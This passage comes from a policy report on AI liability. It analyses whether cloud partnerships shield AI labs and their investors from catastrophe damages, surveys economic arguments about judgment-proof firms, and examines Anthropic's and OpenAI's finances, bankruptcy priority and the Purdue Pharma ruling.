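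Some evidence suggests that the practice spread well beyond taxis and tankers. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980. They focused on hazards such as workplace carcinogens, where illness appears long after exposure and a company has years to move its assets out of reach. They attributed a 20% increase in the number of small corporations to large companies handing over risky work, and connected the trend to changes in liability rules in the early 1970s. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that the study doesn't report how many of the small firms were subsidiaries and how many were independent. Later evidence is mixed. Che and Spier cite a study finding that the oil industry as a whole became more integrated as liability grew, the opposite of what this theory would suggest. Ringleb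 and Wiggins also did not measure how carefully the small firms did the work.

In *The Death of Liability* (1996), LoPucki compared the liability system to a poker game in which players can win without putting many chips in the pot, where the chips are a firm's wealth and the pot is whatever a court can seize. He thought other scholars had concentrated too much on how companies isolate risks and too little on how they isolate assets. In his basic strategy, one company does the dangerous work while another holds the valuable property. Cheap computerised record-keeping was making such structures easier to run, so he predicted that soon nobody would leave significant wealth where a court could seize it. That prediction looks too strong thirty years later, given that Google still develops Gemini in-house with all its wealth exposed.

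But LoPucki's emphasis on assets applies well to the AI partnerships. A lab that rents its computing doesn't own the data centres, which are among the most valuable physical assets in the business, so its victims can't seize them. The lab does own its models, but a model that has just caused a disaster might not sell for much.

LoPucki's closest parallel to the partnerships is hazardous waste, because it involved independent companies. He suggests that the waste-disposal industry may have begun when large manufacturers, facing new liability for toxic waste, hired small contractors that could take on both the work and the liability.

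### Not all outside money makes a firm careless

Financing that protects an investor from accident victims does not always make the firm less careful, as Che and Spier show with a hypothetical taxi business. An entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a medallion, and the business will bring in another $200. There is a one-in-ten chance of an accident that does $1,000 of damage. If the lender has first claim on the medallion, an accident victim gets only $200, instead of the $500 the victim would get with first claim on everything. On average, the secured loan costs victims $30, and the entrepreneur gains the same amount through a lower interest rate.

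Yet the entrepreneur drives more carefully with the secured loan. The secured lender faces no risk and charges no interest, so the entrepreneur has the full $200 to lose. A lender who ranked behind the victim would charge about 11% to cover the risk, leaving the entrepreneur with only $167 to lose. Suppose careful driving takes $18 worth of effort and cuts the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%. This reduces the entrepreneur's expected loss by $20 with the secured loan but by only $16.70 with the other loan, so the effort is worthwhile only with the secured loan.

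The entrepreneur might not stop at $300. If the entrepreneur borrowed against the $200 as well and spent the money, they would have nothing left to lose and would stop driving carefully. Che and Spier also find that selling shares to outsiders gives the entrepreneur less reason to be careful than a secured loan of the same size. Outside shareholders bear part of any loss, but the entrepreneur must still make the effort to prevent it.

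This cuts both ways for the cloud partnerships. A cheap, well-protected loan from a cloud company is bad for the lab's victims but may leave the lab's owners with more to lose, and so with more reason to be careful. The partners' large shareholdings are the less favourable kind of money on this model. A lab's founders bear a smaller share of any disaster after selling part of the company to Amazon or Google, though they still have to do the work of preventing it. (If care is simply a bill that the lab pays, all the shareholders split it in the same proportions as the loss, and selling shares makes no difference.)

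### Why a cloud partner might prefer speed

AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that the quickest way to profit from AI is through the demand it creates for cloud services. If so, a cloud company earns money as its partner lab trains and runs more models, well before anyone knows whether they are safe.

Suppose that the $100 million safeguard is a delay to test a model for longer before release, which loses the lab $100 million in profit. A partner that owns 15% of the lab bears $15 million of this through its shares. It also loses the profit on the computing that the model would have used, say another $40 million. In return, its shares are less likely to become worthless. If the lab has $10 billion at stake, that is worth $7.5 million to the partner, or 15% of the lab's $50 million benefit. The partner would be giving up $55 million to save $7.5 million, a much worse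 bargain than the lab's own.

The lab and its partner would disagree if the lab had between $20 billion and about $73 billion at stake, because the lab would gain from waiting and the partner would still lose. These figures leave out the computing profits that the partner would lose if the lab collapsed. Including them would narrow the range, but not by much if the partner could quickly rent the machines to someone else.

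Now suppose the partner had developed the model itself and could pay for the whole disaster. The delay would cost it $140 million in profit from the model and the computing but cut its expected liability by $500 million, so it would wait. The only change from the earlier example is the removal of the legal boundary between the two companies, and the critics' case depends mainly on this comparison.

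Amazon and Google have almost no votes with which to push Anthropic to move faster, but some of the money they have offered depends on computing milestones or revenue targets, both of which reward growth. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*'s survey of AI law, argues against judging influence by votes. OpenAI and Anthropic gave their boards unusual freedom from shareholders because they feared the pressure to maximise profit. According to the chapter, this left them exposed to "superstakeholders", such as key employees and cloud suppliers, who have a large stake in a lab's future profits and whom a lab can't easily do without.

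The chapter's main example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors responsible were leaving. Microsoft had no vote on that board, so the episode is good evidence that a cloud partner can have power without one. It is weaker evidence about safety, because Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI and would probably have objected to Altman's dismissal in almost any circumstances. The allegation that Microsoft approved the release of GPT-4o knowing that OpenAI had cut its testing short is more relevant to safety, but it has not been proven.

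### Who applies the argument to AI

Weil and Friedman apply the argument to AI developers. Weil imagines a system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the company would have no financial reason to prevent the harm from growing beyond that point. He also doubts that anyone could collect damages after a catastrophe bad enough to stop the courts from working, and nobody could sue over human extinction. In Shavell's terms, the developer would pay no damages for some of the worst outcomes, regardless of its assets.

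Friedman, who wrote as a law student, thinks competition makes the problem worse, because a lab that moves people and computing power from building models to making them safe may fall behind rivals that don't. He quotes Elon Musk, who said he had been "dragging [his] feet" on AI and humanoid robots until he decided they were coming whether or not he took part.

Competition is a separate problem from the liability shield, and removing the shield wouldn't fix it. Suppose that delaying the model would also shift $300 million of profit from the lab to its rivals. Society as a whole loses nothing from this shift, because the rivals gain what the lab loses. But waiting now costs the lab $400 million, so it won't wait unless it stands to lose more than $80 billion in a disaster. If the rivals would gain $500 million, the lab wouldn't wait even if it could pay for the entire disaster, because waiting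 would cost it $600 million and save it at most $500 million.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, likewise treats inability to pay as one of several reasons why AI developers may take too little care. Others include the race for market share, rivals' ability to use a developer's safety research for free, and founders' overconfidence. The more these other factors contribute, the less of the problem can be attributed to the liability shield alone. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a professional interest in the subject.

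Shavell's argument applies more straightforwardly to small companies that build products on AI models. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies it to AI legal services, which often come from young companies with little money. A start-up whose software botches thousands of wills could owe far more than it will ever have. However, its customers have usually accepted terms that limit its liability, unlike a stranger whose computer is infected by a worm.

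Weil and Friedman discuss developers but not the cloud companies behind them, and Trout also focuses on developers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* and AI Now discuss the cloud companies, but the first is about who controls the labs and the second is about market power. The FTC staff studied competition. The argument that cloud partnerships in particular weaken safety incentives therefore has to combine work on companies that can't pay with work on the companies that finance and supply them. Both bodies of work are respectable, but none of these authors has tested the combined argument.

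### Motive and effect

Critics sometimes conflate the claim that the cloud companies chose these partnerships to avoid liability with the claim that the partnerships reduce the incentive to take care, whatever anyone intended.

Hansmann and Kraakman describe tobacco and waste companies that publicly acknowledged setting up subsidiaries to avoid tort liability. Philip Morris, for example, formed a holding company to protect each of its businesses from debts and legal claims arising from the others. None of the critics of the AI partnerships cites a comparable statement from a cloud company.

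A simpler explanation for the partnerships is that the labs needed money and computers. BCLP describes OpenAI as in effect a research lab short of capital when it partnered with Microsoft in 2019. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* gives the same reason for OpenAI's complicated set of subsidiaries, which let a nonprofit sell shares to investors. Fortune's *A.I. startups like OpenAI and Anthropic must partner with tech giants* (2023) described going without a big technology company as "impossibly expensive" for an AI start-up.

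The claim that the partnerships weaken safety incentives doesn't depend on bad motives, because Shavell's model doesn't include intentions. In early 2023 Google paid $300 million for about 10% of Anthropic, which implies a value of about $3 billion for the whole company. A lab of that size would have refused the $100 million safeguard under either liability rule, even if everyone involved had thought only about computing bills.

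The claim needs an alternative to compare the partnerships with. If the alternative is a cloud company that owns its lab outright and is liable for what the lab does, the partnership clearly gives both sides less reason to take care. If the alternative is a lab with no rich partner, the effect is much less clear. That lab would probably be poorer, so it would have less to lose, but it would also have less computing power and might be unable to build a model capable of causing a $100 billion disaster. Critics usually make the first comparison, which is the right one for deciding whether cloud companies should share the labs' liability, but it can't show that the labs would be safer if the cloud companies had never invested.

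A company can also keep an arrangement for a different reason than it had for adopting it. Amazon may not have considered tort law when it first invested in Anthropic, but it surely would now if someone proposed merging the two businesses more closely in a way that made Amazon liable for Claude.

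## The case that separate liability does little harm or is worth its cost

Some defenders of the liability shield think it barely affects safety, because the labs' owners already have a great deal to lose and any carelessness has other causes. Others accept that the shield may reduce safety somewhat but think that removing it would do more harm. Evidence for one claim does little to support the other.

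### A lab with $500 billion to lose

The critics' argument is strongest for a small lab. A lab with $10 billion at stake won't pay $100 million for a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%, because that reduces the lab's own expected loss by only $50 million. But the owners of a lab worth $500 billion, a third of Anthropic's value when it went public, would bear the full $100 billion. The safeguard would reduce their expected loss by $500 million, as much as it reduces society's, so they would buy it.

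The cloud partner would now also prefer to delay the release for more testing. In the earlier example, the delay cost a partner with a 15% stake in the lab $55 million in profit, but its share of the avoided damages is now $75 million.

Larger disasters bring the problem back. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of doing $2 trillion of harm, and a $5 billion safeguard would halve the risk. The safeguard would reduce expected harm by $10 billion but the owners' expected loss by only $2.5 billion, because they can't lose more than $500 billion, so they would refuse to buy it. Under negligence they would just break even, provided a court would consider whether they had installed this safeguard, because installing it would remove their whole expected loss of $5 billion. A cloud company that was liable for the whole $2 trillion, and could pay it, would want the safeguard.

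| Amount the lab has at stake | Possible harm | Cost of safeguard | Saving to society | Saving to owners (strict liability) | Do they buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 billion | $100 million | $500 million | $50 million | No |
| $500 billion | $100 billion | $100 million | $500 million | $500 million | Yes |
| $500 billion | $2 trillion | $5 billion | $10 billion | $2.5 billion | No |

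Also, most of a $500 billion market value is profit that investors expect in the future. The disaster might destroy much of that value before any court ruled, as customers left or the government shut the model down. If the lab was worth only $60 billion by then, the victims of the $100 billion disaster could collect at most $60 billion. This loss of value would reduce compensation more than it would weaken incentives. The owners would still lose the full $500 billion, so beforehand they would have a strong financial reason to prevent the disaster. But once the value was gone, they would have no financial reason to stop the harm from getting worse.

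The lab's value could also fall for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a rival releasing a better model. If it fell below $20 billion, the owners would go back to refusing the $100 million safeguard. If the government thought the lab too important to lose and rescued it after an accident, the owners might not lose the full $500 billion.

### Accidents and poor sales

In the simplest version of the judgment-proof problem, a firm can lose only the assets it has today. Trout draws on a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric. *Abatement, Care, and Compliance by Firms in Financial Distress* (2017) assumes that bankruptcy also costs the owners their future profits. How careful the owners are then depends on whether an accident or poor sales is more likely to bankrupt the firm.

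The owners of a firm that mainly fears an accident may take too much care, because bankruptcy can cost them more than the harm the accident does. Suppose a lab has $10 billion in assets and expects future profits worth another $40 billion, but can't quickly borrow against those profits. It runs a 1% risk of an accident that does $20 billion of harm. The accident would bankrupt the lab and cost its owners all $50 billion, so they would pay up to $250 million to halve the risk, even though halving it prevents only $100 million of expected harm.

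Now suppose the same lab mainly fears running out of money. It faces the original 1% risk of a $100 billion disaster, and a safeguard that would halve that risk costs $40 million. In the simple judgment-proof model, the lab buys the safeguard, because its owners can lose only their $10 billion in assets and halving the risk saves them $50 million on average. If we also count the future profits they would lose, halving the risk saves them $250 million. But if installing the safeguard takes months, and the delay raises the chance of running out of money by 0.5 percentage points, the owners lose another $250 million on average. The safeguard then costs them $290 million in all, so they skip it and take less care than the simple model predicts.

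The model assumes that spending on care never helps sales, which is reasonable for harm to strangers but not for harm to customers. It also assumes that a firm's profits cluster around one likely figure, whereas AI labs seem likely to either succeed hugely or fail. Evans and Gilpatric recognise that a company making a big new bet may face this kind of split, and that more assets can then sometimes mean less care.

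Evidence from pollution fits the claim about financial pressure. Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, followed roughly 350 American firms that went bankrupt and held permits to release pollutants into public waterways. The rate at which they exceeded their permitted limits rose by 50% as bankruptcy approached, then returned to its earlier level once they had filed. Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, found that firms spill more in years when they are short of cash and in the years just after. Spills also rose after outside shocks that hurt firms' finances and fell after shocks that helped them. However, routine pollution is very different from a rare catastrophe, and firms short of cash differ from firms that the law shields from liability.

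Trout thinks the AI start-ups are more like the lab that fears running out of money. Many were making large losses when he wrote in December 2025, and falling behind a rival threatened them more immediately than a lawsuit over a disaster that might never happen. This is less obviously true of a company worth $1.5 trillion.

A cloud partner's investment moves the lab further from bankruptcy, which on this model should make the lab more careful. But Anthropic owes its three cloud suppliers at least $276 billion over the next decade whether or not it uses the computing, which makes a bad year for sales much more dangerous.

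### Races, copying and overconfidence

Trout argued in earlier work that the main distortion in the AI industry was judgment-proofness, meaning that developers can't pay the full damages they might owe. After examining whether the leading developers could pay about $20 billion in damages, he was surprised to conclude that other factors matter more.

One is the race for market share. Labs spend heavily on problems that put customers off, such as models that make things up, because the lab that fixes them will sell more. Preventing a rare disaster brings no such reward. Trout cites a survey by Grace and colleagues in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority or much more. Fewer chose "much more" when the examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions, which Trout takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are the neglected ones. (It is indirect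 evidence, since it measures what researchers want and not what labs spend.)

Labs can also copy one another's safety research. Suppose a new method of containing models costs $300 million to develop and would save each of five labs $100 million in expected damages. Together they would save $500 million, but whichever lab developed the method would lose $200 million, so none of them would develop it. This would happen even if every lab could pay every claim in full.

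Labs share a reputation as well. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, public anger and new regulation hurt every American nuclear operator, including the careful ones. Much of the harm from a careless firm's accident can therefore fall on its competitors. The operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants only after the accident, though Trout regards it as an unusually successful case of self-regulation. A shared reputation can also give firms a reason to keep quiet about accidents. When the plant's owner sued the manufacturer and damaging details began to emerge, other operators pressed for a quick settlement.

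Finally, Trout thinks that start-up founders tend to be overconfident, and that competition selects for the most overconfident among them. The lab willing to build the most powerful system fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Even if labs mean well, the more of them there are making their own decisions, the more likely it is that one will release something it has wrongly judged to be safe.

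All this is good evidence that removing the liability shield wouldn't be enough, but weaker evidence that the shield does little harm, because its effect adds to other distortions. A lab that already neglects rare disasters because of the race has even less reason to prevent them if strangers bear most of the losses. Trout chose $20 billion because it is about the most that insurers could cover, so his conclusion doesn't extend to a disaster a hundred times larger.

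Trout also suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. He may be right. But the shield protects the cloud partner, so it matters more whether Amazon would behave differently if it had to pay for Claude's accidents. It would surely at least ask to see the test results. A liable partner with stakes in several labs would also have a reason to pay for the $300 million containment method, because it would benefit from the savings at each lab.

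### What limited liability buys

The classic defence of limited liability is that it lets people own companies they know little about. *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985) lists six benefits, most of which depend on investors being able to stay passive.

Suppose an investor with $1 million puts $1,000 into each of a hundred companies. Under limited liability, the failure of one company costs the investor $1,000. Under unlimited liability, a single failure could take the whole $1 million, so spreading the money around would increase the risk. The investor would do better to own a few companies and watch their managers closely. The investor would also have to watch the other shareholders, because if they were poor, creditors would pursue the richest shareholder. Shares would be worth less to rich buyers than to poor ones, so they would have no single market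 price, and takeovers would be harder. Managers would turn down promising but risky projects to avoid ruining their shareholders. Raising money would cost companies more, and some useful projects would never happen.

Easterbrook and Fischel accept that limited liability imposes a cost on accident victims, whom nobody pays in advance for the risk. They think insurance reduces this cost, because managers buy it to keep an accident from bankrupting the company and ending their careers. But they add that policies exclude very large losses, which are the kind at issue in this report.

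The defence fits Amazon and Google poorly, because neither is a small investor with a hundred shareholdings to track. Some of the early contracts gave the partner advance notice of a lab's important decisions or access to its source code. A partner with such rights is not a passive investor, even if its shares carry no votes. It can monitor the lab easily, and its engineers would understand what they saw.

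Easterbrook and Fischel concede that if a court makes a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts, no individual faces unlimited liability, because the parent's own shareholders can still lose only their shares. The benefits of diversified investment and tradable shares therefore remain. The same would be true if Amazon had to pay for Anthropic's accidents, although Amazon doesn't control Anthropic as a parent controls a subsidiary.

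They nevertheless oppose making affiliated companies liable for one another in general, and use taxis as an example. If courts treated a large fleet as one business but left independent one-cab firms alone, the one-cab firms would have lower costs and would gradually replace the fleet. Accident victims might end up worse off, since bigger firms tend to carry more insurance. Similarly, if owning shares in a lab made a cloud company liable, the company could sell the shares and keep the computing contract. The lab would then raise money from investors with less to lose. This is a strong objection to a rule based on shares alone, but a weaker one to a rule based on the whole relationship, because Anthropic could replace Amazon's money far more easily than Amazon's data centres.

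Financiers charge for liability when the law imposes it. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) studied a 2008 American court ruling that made it harder for companies to escape certain clean-up duties through bankruptcy, leaving their creditors with more of the cost. Bond prices fell and loans became more expensive, as defenders of limited liability would expect. But the ruling also gave the creditors of firms near bankruptcy a reason to press for lower emissions. The higher loan costs were not entirely waste either, because others had previously borne that risk without being paid for it.

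### Who can prevent the accident most cheaply

A common principle in the economics of accidents is to put liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Trout reports growing agreement among scholars that for AI this is the developer rather than the user or operator. The lab trains the model, tests it and decides when to release it. Suppose that halving the risk of a disaster would cost the lab $100 million but its cloud partner $400 million, because the partner would have to repeat much of the lab's work from outside. Making the lab liable then seems the obvious choice.

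However, a liable partner wouldn't have to do the work itself. It could pay the lab $100 million to do it, or make the safeguard a condition of its next investment. The two companies already negotiate with each other. The hospital in the worm case can't make such a deal, so making sure the hospital is compensated matters much more than which company pays first.

The principle also assumes that liability will influence the party who bears it. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue looks for the "cheapest deterrable cost avoider". For physical injuries, he would hold manufacturers and deployers liable regardless of fault, partly because liability does little to change how consumers behave. Further liability also doesn't deter a lab once the damages exceed everything it has at stake, even if the lab could have prevented the harm cheaply.

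The cloud provider may be able to take some precautions more easily than the lab. It runs the data centre, so it might be able to block suspicious traffic from a test environment, or switch the machines off, faster than the lab could.

### Juries and deep pockets

In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (Hyperdimensional, February 2025), the policy writer Dean Ball argues more broadly against expanding AI liability. In the mid-twentieth century, American judges and scholars expanded product liability, hoping companies would compete on safety. Ball considers the result a failure. Doctors ordered unnecessary tests to protect themselves, vaccine makers left the market, and malpractice insurance premiums rose by 30% a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s. He also distrusts juries on technical questions. One jury awarded $289 million, later cut to $21 million, to a groundskeeper who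 blamed his cancer on the weedkiller Roundup, although the Environmental Protection Agency had rated its main ingredient unlikely to cause cancer.

His most relevant point for cloud partners is that victims sue the richest plausible defendant, not the one most to blame. Someone hit by an uninsured driver may sue the car's manufacturer. By the same logic, lawyers would add Amazon or Microsoft to every claim against a lab, however small the cloud company's part in the harm. A rule could limit this by making the cloud partner pay only what a liable lab couldn't, which would keep the partner out of ordinary cases.

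In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball proposes that AI companies and their business customers divide most risks by contract, perhaps with AI systems negotiating the terms. Another of his options would protect companies from liability if they followed good industry practice. He concedes that contracts alone probably wouldn't cover catastrophes and suggests collective insurance for those. He also thinks liability only weakly encourages companies to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme costs.

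If Ball is right about managers, the shield does little harm, because exposing cloud partners to claims over catastrophes wouldn't change much. This is slightly at odds with his historical account, in which liability drove vaccine makers out of business. Both can be true if companies respond to frequent lawsuits but ignore rare disasters. In that case, though, liability limited to catastrophes shouldn't scare off investors either.

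Readers of Hyperdimensional replied that a bystander has no contract with the developer. If a careless developer injures a bystander, somebody has to bear the loss, and leaving it with the victim is as much a policy choice as shifting it to someone else. The bystander could have done nothing to prevent the injury, but the developer could have made its product safer. Ball answered that contracts can deal with some harm to third parties and that he suspects the remaining cases are fairly rare. Those cases may be rare, but they include harm from an escaped worm.

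At the other extreme, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model law that would make developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable for catastrophes they cause. Strict liability alone would not increase the amount a lab's owners could lose.

Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because it better accounts for AI's benefits to people other than the developer. A lab that pays for all the harm it causes but receives only some of the benefit may do too little of something valuable. This supports a fault-based rule but leaves open who should pay when a careless lab runs out of money.

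Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability for AI businesses could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Many people already have insurance that covers their injuries, so they would in effect pay twice for coverage, once through their own premiums and again through higher prices. The objection is weaker for catastrophes. Trout finds that existing policies leave the economy largely uninsured against them, so there is little coverage to duplicate.

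### Policing customers and starving new labs

Ball's examples of defensive behaviour suggest what a liable cloud company might do. Suppose a start-up brings the company $300,000 a year in profit, and the company would be liable if the start-up's model released a worm that did $50 billion of damage. Even if the chance is only one in 100,000 a year, the expected cost is $500,000 a year. The company would have to raise its price or drop the customer. If it couldn't tell dangerous start-ups from safe ones, it would treat them all alike or start inspecting their code and data. Security researchers and biologists doing lawful work would probably look the most suspicious.

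This is a serious objection to making every host liable for every customer, but a much weaker one to a rule for the few cloud companies that own large stakes in a lab and have inside access to its work. Amazon could be liable for Anthropic without having any reason to read a small customer's files.

It is harder to answer the concern that partners would stop funding independent labs if they were liable for the harm those labs caused. Google paid $300 million for about 10% of Anthropic in early 2023. If that stake had carried a 1% chance of having to pay for a $100 billion disaster, the expected cost would have been $1 billion, more than three times the investment, and Google would probably not have invested. The same expected cost would hardly matter to Amazon today, because its stake is worth about $220 billion. Liability would therefore discourage investment mainly in young labs, whose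 models are usually the least capable of causing a disaster.

A rule that applied only once a lab's models reached a certain capability level would reduce this problem, but investors in a young lab would still expect the liability. Some labs might never start, and others might sell themselves to a cloud company. More development would then happen inside companies like Google, which already bear the full cost of their own models' accidents. Customers would have fewer suppliers. On Trout's account, however, having fewer labs could also slow the race for market share and reduce the chance that one releases something dangerous by mistake.

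## Could the leading AI labs pay for a large disaster?

Anthropic could now pay $20 billion in damages out of its own cash. OpenAI would probably need more money from investors to do so, and many smaller labs couldn't do it at all. For harm in the trillions of dollars, even the cloud companies might not have enough.

### The $20 billion test

In 2025 Trout asked whether each of the main AI developers would go bankrupt if a court ordered it to pay $20 billion. He chose that sum because he thought no company had more than that in total liability cover. The largest policies he found, for airlines and nuclear operators, cover a few billion dollars each, and a few companies hold several such policies.

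Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed easily. In mid-2025, each had hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) and in yearly revenue.

Many of the start-ups could not have paid the $20 billion. The French lab Mistral was earning about $30 million a year and the Canadian lab Cohere about $100 million. Anthropic was a possible exception. It was earning only about $2 billion a year, but investors valued it at about $60 billion and might have rescued it. Trout was similarly unsure about OpenAI, which reportedly lost $5 billion in 2024 but had a valuation of $300 billion. Its investors might have paid to protect their stakes, or they might have bankrupted it by rushing to get their money out.

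He thought xAI was safer, partly because it controlled a supercomputer and partly because Elon Musk, then worth about $374 billion, backed it. Musk's wealth is a weak reason, because the victims would have had to hope that he chose to pay. xAI's parent company, SpaceX, could afford the $20 billion, but victims would have to hope that it chose to pay too. SpaceX raised $85.7 billion when it went public in June, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

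### Anthropic's and OpenAI's finances in late 2026

Trout expected the start-ups to become either very judgment-proof or hardly judgment-proof at all. Anthropic is now hardly judgment-proof, at least for a $20 billion claim, since its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $17 billion.

Anthropic's reported losses make it look financially weaker than it is. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but its costs included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme and $5.0 billion for computing rented at short notice. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that renting at short notice is much more expensive than booking capacity years ahead.

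The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of it was an accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares. When its shares became more valuable, the notes did too, and accounting rules treat the increase as an expense even though no cash leaves the company. (The notes do matter in a bankruptcy. Until a note converts, its holder is a creditor and competes with accident victims. After conversion, the holder is a shareholder and gets paid after them.)

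Cash is a better guide to whether Anthropic could pay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion by late October and still had $131 billion of it. Its share sale in November raised more than $100 billion. Some of that went to existing shareholders who sold alongside the company, so Anthropic probably has between $131 billion and $230 billion, less what it has spent since. It could pay a $20 billion judgment and keep operating. It could also pay the full $50 billion in the escaped worm example, where the lab had only $20 billion.

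However, Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it has. Its commitments total $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and about $447.5 billion of this is due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). That is roughly $105 billion a year, compared with annual revenue of $68 billion at the third-quarter rate. Only $213.8 billion of the total is in contracts that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions not yet met. If its sales stop growing, the cash that could now pay victims will go to suppliers.

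OpenAI is in a weaker position, though outsiders know less about its finances because it doesn't publish its accounts. It made about $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Press reports put its operating loss at $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion, with the higher figure including stock-based pay. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). A $20 billion judgment would use up as much cash as about five months of normal operations at this year's rate.

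Investors would probably have to supply that money. OpenAI has been trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and has had to give investors more time to decide. It also has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. A judgment of this size would double the amount it needed to raise, just as its prospects got worse. Investors who think OpenAI is worth close to $1.25 trillion would still have good reason to pay. OpenAI therefore probably passes the test, but as in 2025, this is because others might choose to rescue it.

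### Why market value isn't money

In early December 2026, Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.4 trillion, at least six times its cash. Most of that value is expected future profit, which no court can seize now, and the shares belong to the shareholders, not the lab.

A lab can turn some of its market value into cash by selling new shares, but only at the price investors will pay after the disaster. Suppose a lab has $100 billion in cash, and the rest of its business is worth $300 billion once customers and regulators have reacted. If it owes $250 billion in damages, it can pay $100 billion from cash and raise the other $150 billion by selling half of the company to new investors. If it owes $500 billion, it will go bankrupt, because the damages exceed the combined value of its cash and business, and nobody will buy new shares when all the money raised would go to the victims.

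The cash may also be gone by the time a court rules, because lawsuits over a major disaster can take years. If victims sued Anthropic today and won in 2030, they could collect only from what it had left after four more years of computing bills. By then, Anthropic might have much more money than it does now or almost none.

A lab's other assets are harder to sell. Trout points out that at the start-ups these are mostly algorithms, brands and their staff's knowledge. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so many of the best researchers could leave for a rival within days. Whoever bought the lab's models at a bankruptcy auction might not get the people who knew how to improve them.

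Cash is usually the best measure of what a lab could pay quickly. Eventually, the lab could pay up to its cash plus the value of its business after the disaster.

### Who gets paid first

An American company that can't pay its debts will often file for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets it keep operating while it works out a plan with its creditors. Secured lenders are paid first, then the costs of running the company during the bankruptcy, then certain debts such as recent wages and taxes. Accident victims and other ordinary creditors share what remains in proportion to what each is owed. Shareholders normally get nothing until every creditor has been paid in full.

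Suppose a bankrupt lab is worth $200 billion, including its cash. It owes secured lenders $40 billion, and running it during the bankruptcy costs $10 billion. That leaves $150 billion for ordinary creditors. If the victims are the only ordinary creditors and are owed $300 billion, they get 50 cents on the dollar.

If the lab also owes its suppliers $100 billion for cancelling computing contracts, the $150 billion has to cover $400 billion of claims, so everyone gets 37.5 cents on the dollar. The suppliers collect $37.5 billion that would otherwise have gone to the victims.

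These claims could be very large for a lab with $895.4 billion of commitments. They would be smaller than that total, because a supplier normally has to subtract what it can earn by renting the capacity to someone else, and bankruptcy law caps what landlords can claim for a broken lease. But if a tenth of Anthropic's commitments turned into claims, its suppliers would still be owed about $90 billion. A frightening accident might also reduce demand for computing across the industry, which would make the machines harder to rent out and increase the suppliers' claims.

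As a supplier, a cloud partner could do better than the victims. If the lab wanted to go on selling its model, it would need computing every day, and the bills for that would count as running costs, which come before the victims' claims. If it wanted to keep its existing cloud contract, it would generally have to pay off its arrears in full. A hospital has nothing that the lab needs, so it has no such leverage. (A judge can move a creditor to the back of the queue for serious misconduct, but this is uncommon.)

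Dina reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to borrow to pay for their growth. More borrowing would leave victims with less if the lenders demanded collateral, as it did with New York's taxi companies.

A bankrupt company can give victims a claim on its future profits by paying them in shares. The Californian utility PG&E went bankrupt in 2019 after its equipment started deadly wildfires. Its bankruptcy plan put $13.5 billion into a trust for the victims, half of it in shares. This works only if the business survives, and it would leave the hospital in the worm case dependent on the success of the lab that harmed it.

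### What the Purdue Pharma ruling means for a cloud partner

Suppose some of the worm's victims also sue the lab's cloud partner, alleging that the partner's staff saw the worm escaping and did nothing. The partner might offer $10 billion to the victims' fund in the lab's bankruptcy if every victim gives up the right to sue it. It would then make a single payment instead of facing a million separate lawsuits.

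Some American courts used to approve such deals even if a minority of victims objected. The Supreme Court stopped this in June 2024, in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma*. Purdue, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, had filed for bankruptcy while facing thousands of lawsuits. The Sackler family, which owned it, had taken about $11 billion out of the company in the decade before the bankruptcy. They offered to pay up to $6 billion towards the settlement if the court protected them from opioid claims, although they hadn't filed for bankruptcy themselves. By five votes to four, the justices held that bankruptcy law doesn't allow a court to release people in the Sacklers' position from claims without the claimants' consent.

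The cloud partner's payment would therefore release it only from the claims of victims who agreed to the deal. The rest could still sue, so the partner would probably offer less or try harder to persuade every victim to agree. The dissenting justices feared that such rulings would cost victims money by destroying settlements. In Purdue's case, the family eventually offered more. Under a new plan that a judge approved in November 2025, the family will pay $6.5 billion to $7 billion, and only creditors who consent will give up their claims against the family.

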